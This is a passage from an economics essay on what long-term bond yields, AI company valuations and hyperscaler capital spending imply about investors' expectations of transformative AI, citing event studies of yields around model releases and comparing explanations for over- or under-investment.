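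Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has less reason to save. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar in 2050 will hardly matter, and if AI kills everyone, it won't matter at all. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Adding the danger of extinction to Ramsey's condition gives

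r = ρ + θg + yearly chance of extinction

With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, one threshold for transformative AI, implies a rate of 31%.

Investors who think transformative AI is merely possible would demand much less. Suppose there is a chance p that money becomes worthless within T years, through abundance or extinction, and otherwise life goes on as before. The yield on a bond that pays off in T years then rises by about −ln(1 − p) / T:

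| Chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Wachter and Wachter put the 30-year real yield on American government bonds at 2.7%. If AI accounted for all of that yield, and impatience and ordinary growth for none, the implied chance of transformative AI by the 2050s would be 56%. If AI accounted for only 0.7 percentage points, the chance would be 19%. Under this simple model, the yield is therefore consistent with a substantial probability of transformative AI by then, but not with near-certainty.

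Chow and colleagues find that higher real yields have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The data include few independent observations, because a 20-year period starting in 2000 mostly overlaps with one starting in 2001. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

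They consider share prices a less reliable guide. Faster growth would increase profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and the risk of extinction would also lower share prices.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the link between growth and interest rates, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". Andrews and Farboodi note, for example, that rates need not rise if growth comes from new kinds of goods, since future money would then buy things that don't exist today.

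Interest rates might barely move even if investors expect AI to raise growth a lot. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI eventually raises growth to about 7% a year on average. With moderate risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because growth is so uncertain that people still want safe savings. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by three percentage points.

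### What bonds do when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term American government bond yields fell around the 30 release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether the falls were due to chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Falls as large as the real ones were rare over the 15 trading days before and after a release (p = 0.04, allowing for the number of bonds tested). The evidence was weaker over 30 days on each side (p = 0.13).

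The falls came mostly around the 17 dates when Metaculus forecasters moved general AI closer, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. In a simple model, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and all 30 releases together would have lowered it by 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that good news about AI made bond investors so pessimistic while the hyperscalers more than doubled their capital spending.

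Other explanations allow yields to fall while investors become more optimistic about growth:

- AI could enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds fall behind and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- Rich households save a larger share of their income, as in Caballero's model of a self-fulfilling boom, and the extra saving lowers interest rates.
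- Growth improves the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, cite official estimates that slightly slower growth would cost the American government $572 billion in revenue over ten years and save it only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would therefore make its debt safer.

There is some evidence against the last explanation, since Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default mostly didn't change. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. An earlier model by Maresca (2025) gave the opposite result, with households bidding for wealth before AI arrives and interest rates rising.

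In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fell when companies released closed models, whose weights they kept private, and rose when they released open models, which anyone could download. This would fit the first explanation if closed models concentrate the gains in fewer hands.

Estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four such estimates during three-day windows around AI releases. Across all the windows, the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI releases don't explain the rise. News about government budgets explains about a fifth of it, and news from the central bank explains none.

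Christensen and Rudebusch took their dates from the earlier research on releases, so their result doesn't independently confirm it. Much AI news also comes on other days, such as when Microsoft or Amazon reports its spending.

A Reuters column from May 2026 links AI to rising yields through both the amount of investment and expected productivity. The investment can raise yields even if nobody expects faster growth, because companies that borrow heavily push up interest rates. The Asia Business Daily reports that big technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared the effect to an increase of more than 10% in the supply of long-term government debt.

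Bonds therefore provide little evidence that investors expect explosive growth soon, and only weak evidence that they don't. Share prices add little, since neither the American stock market nor Nvidia moved much around the releases. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 forum post, compares the valuations of AI companies. OpenAI was then worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, $32 billion. The post argues that if all three had a similar chance of building transformative AI, investors in OpenAI were mostly paying for its customers. This argument depends on the assumption of similar chances, but it is consistent with a market that values AI companies largely by their expected sales.

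### Why companies might spend more than their beliefs justify

The revealed-preference calculation assumes that managers are right on average. In a bubble, they expect a 2.7-fold gain but don't get it. Wachter and Wachter write that customers would then refuse to pay for more AI, share prices would fall, and some companies would be unable to pay interest on their debts. They give the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s as an example.

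They also warn against treating excess capacity as proof of a bubble. American railroads eventually abandoned about 63% of their track, but mostly decades after the boom, when cars and highways had replaced them. In the meantime, income per person had nearly tripled. The comparison is less comforting for AI because chips, unlike railroads, won't stay useful for twenty years while demand catches up.

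Racing is a different problem, because each company can be right about AI even if their plans cannot all succeed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted in an interview quoted in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* that everybody would race and that "there will be overbuild". If the race has pushed spending to 1.5 times the efficient amount, as the Bank for International Settlements' estimate suggests, the efficient amount implies a 1.9-fold productivity gain instead of a 2.7-fold one. If spending is three times the efficient amount, the implied gain is only 1.2-fold.

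Wachter and Wachter's separate results for each company don't rule this out. Oracle could justify six times as much capital by expecting to take customers from Amazon, even if the market as a whole didn't grow.

A company might also build data centers because it has plenty of cash and few better uses for it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that business spending on equipment would have fallen in late 2025 without AI, so other opportunities may have been scarce. But the hyperscalers could have given the money to shareholders instead. They have also had to borrow since 2026, so spare cash explains their 2024 spending much better than their 2026 spending.

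These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| AI has already become much more productive | Output from the five companies' capital approaches $2.0 trillion a year, and capex then levels off or falls |
| Companies are investing for gains still to come | Capex falls after a disappointing model, even if revenue is on target |
| Managers are too optimistic | Chips stand idle, and rents fall faster than the price of new computing |
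| Companies are racing | Each company's spending follows its rivals' announcements, and some win while the industry as a whole earns too little |
| Companies have cash to spare | Capex follows profits from advertising and retail, and falls when borrowing gets expensive |

Rents are probably the most useful early sign, because idle capacity would affect them long before companies wrote down their assets. A fall in capex is much less informative, since it is consistent with every row of the table.

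### Why they might spend less

Compared with *GATE*'s planner, investors are spending very little. They may doubt that AI will automate most work, or they may believe it and still dislike the risk. These explanations are hard to tell apart from spending alone, because a company that expects a 2.7-fold gain and requires a 15% return buys as much capital as one that expects a 3.8-fold gain but has raised its required return to 25%. Wachter and Wachter add that managers may stick to what they know or prefer a quiet life.

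Companies' internal plans would help to separate doubt from fear of risk. A company held back by doubt forecasts modest revenue and approves projects that earn 15%, while one held back by fear forecasts much more revenue but rejects those projects. Expected revenue and required return would also show whether Amodei's caution comes from his forecast or from his fear of bankruptcy.

If a company can't get the chips, neither doubt nor fear has much effect on how much it buys, and its purchases are a poor measure of its demand. Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that at least one large buyer wanted more than it had been able to order.
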